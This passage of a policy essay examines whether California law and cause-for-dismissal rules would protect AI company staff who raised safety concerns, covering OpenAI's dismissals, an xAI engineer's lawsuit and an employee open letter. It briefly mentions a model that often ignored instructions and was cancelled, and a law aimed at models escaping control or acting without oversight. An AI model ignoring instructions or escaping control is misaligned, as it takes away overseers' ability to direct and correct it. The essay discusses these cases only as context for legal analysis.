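*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) draws the harsher conclusion that companies left to police themselves will share only what they want to. On 12 September, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators access like that of employees. On 29 September, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a commitment to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. The dismissals became public two days later.

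OpenAI could answer that a promise to admit evaluators does not let each employee decide what to send them. The three authors say they help AI whistleblowers, so they have an interest in stronger protection. Koch also co-wrote the article by Sayidali and colleagues. But their argument about voluntary promises doesn't depend on who was right about the Signal chats, because nobody outside OpenAI can check its explanation.

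### The executive who opposed a product launch

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive. Sayidali and colleagues, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, write that this happened within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The *Journal* called the product an "adult mode" in its headline. OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. She does not appear to have brought a public lawsuit.

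SB 53 would probably not cover her objection, because harm to children from sexual content, however serious, is not a single incident in which a model helps build a weapon, escapes control or commits a crime without oversight. As a safety executive, she might count as a covered employee, and if she raised the objection with her superiors, she chose a suitable recipient. Her general protection under California law would depend on whether she reported something she reasonably believed was illegal. If she did, the state's 90-day presumption would apply, because she was dismissed within weeks.

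A tenured employee in her position could have made the agency prove the discrimination by a preponderance of the evidence. The agency would have had to say what she did and to whom, and the man would probably have had to give evidence if she contested his account. This is a drawback of requiring cause for dismissal, since some people with honest complaints will not want to testify against a senior colleague. The victim may also sue an employer that ignores discrimination.

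Some cause rules require less. In *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall International* (1998), the Supreme Court of California considered an executive whose employer had dismissed him over accusations of sexual harassment. He said it had implicitly promised to dismiss him only for good cause. The court held that the jury should decide whether the employer had reached its conclusion honestly, on reasonable grounds, and after an appropriate investigation that gave him a chance to respond, not whether he had harassed anyone. Under that rule, OpenAI would have to show a fair investigation, but could win even if its executive was innocent. A company could put a similar rule in its analysts' contracts to give them some security without a full trial over every dismissal.

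The timing of her dismissal is weak evidence of retaliation on its own. Someone who opposes a launch may also have discriminated against a colleague, and an employer may learn of both in the same month. Without the investigation file, an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI punished her for a safety objection or dealt properly with a complaint.

### The xAI engineer's lawsuit

A former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in California state court in June 2026. According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, he claims that the company fired him after he repeatedly raised concerns about its chatbot, Grok, including safety and discriminatory bias. No court appears to have ruled on his claims.

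SB 53 appears to cover xAI, so the main uncertainty is whether the engineer's job made him a covered employee. If he worked on Grok's general performance and noticed a danger in passing, he might not qualify. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed who qualifies, and an engineer outside the safety team could be among those excluded.

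His managers would count as recipients under the law if he warned them after it took effect in January. The subject of each warning would then have to be considered separately, as the Federal Circuit did with Teresa Chambers's statements about the Park Police. A warning that Grok could help someone make a biological weapon might qualify. A warning about discriminatory bias almost certainly would not, because biased answers do not kill or seriously injure 50 people in one incident. That warning might have a better chance under California's general whistleblower law if, for example, he reasonably believed that a customer was using Grok to reject job applicants because of their race.

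A rule requiring cause for dismissal would have required xAI to state a reason and prove it. That would help the employee if xAI cited poor work and his reviews were good. It would help less if his managers had told him to stop raising his concerns and dismissed him for continuing, since disobedience can be a cause.

As an at-will employee, he must first connect his dismissal to a particular protected warning. Having raised concerns repeatedly could help him, because xAI would find it harder to claim that nobody knew about them. But if he raised them for a year before xAI acted, the company could argue that it had tolerated his dissent and dismissed him for something else.

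### Critics who kept their jobs

AI companies have tolerated much public criticism from their staff. In July, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, calling for slower development of the most advanced systems. Korbak and colleagues report that 394 of them worked at OpenAI. Wang had coined the term "pacing," which the letter used.

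OpenAI could have dismissed any of the 394 without proving cause, yet there are no reports that it punished them as a group. The EPA, whose career staff mostly had tenure, quickly put many signers of a staff dissent letter on leave. This may be partly because some AI executives also wanted to slow down, while the EPA's leaders rejected nearly everything in their employees' letter. It would also be expensive for OpenAI to lose hundreds of skilled people to its rivals at once, but a lone analyst does not have that protection.

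The three researchers had openly criticised the company. On 10 September Balesni posted that he worked at OpenAI and thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill everyone. The next day Korbak wrote that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does" and very happy that he could say so. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) reports that other AI employees were making similar statements at the time.

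This is some of the best evidence for OpenAI's side. If OpenAI wanted to punish opinions, there were many other people it could have chosen, and it had let these three speak for weeks. But the evidence does not rule out retaliation for what they told evaluators or executives, which could embarrass the company more than a post about human extinction. Someone who expresses general pessimism reveals no secrets and identifies no manager's mistake, while an evaluator who learns that a particular test lacked monitoring can publish a finding that the company has to answer.

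Other critics have left. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September, warning that the leading laboratories were gambling with people's lives. His resignation drew lawmakers' attention, but Anthropic lost someone who could have objected to its next decision from inside.

Public cases in which an employee's dissent reversed a company's decision are much harder to find. OpenAI cancelled the release of a model called Astra 6.1 in September because it judged the model unreliable and found that it often ignored instructions. Somebody must have tested the model and reported the results, and managers acted on them, as they should. But no public account suggests that an analyst had to fight for the cancellation.

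By late October OpenAI had also paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the House Democrats' letter. In July, employees had called for a slower pace, but by October the company had faced further security incidents, a state investigation and questions from Congress, so it is unclear whether the employees influenced the decision.
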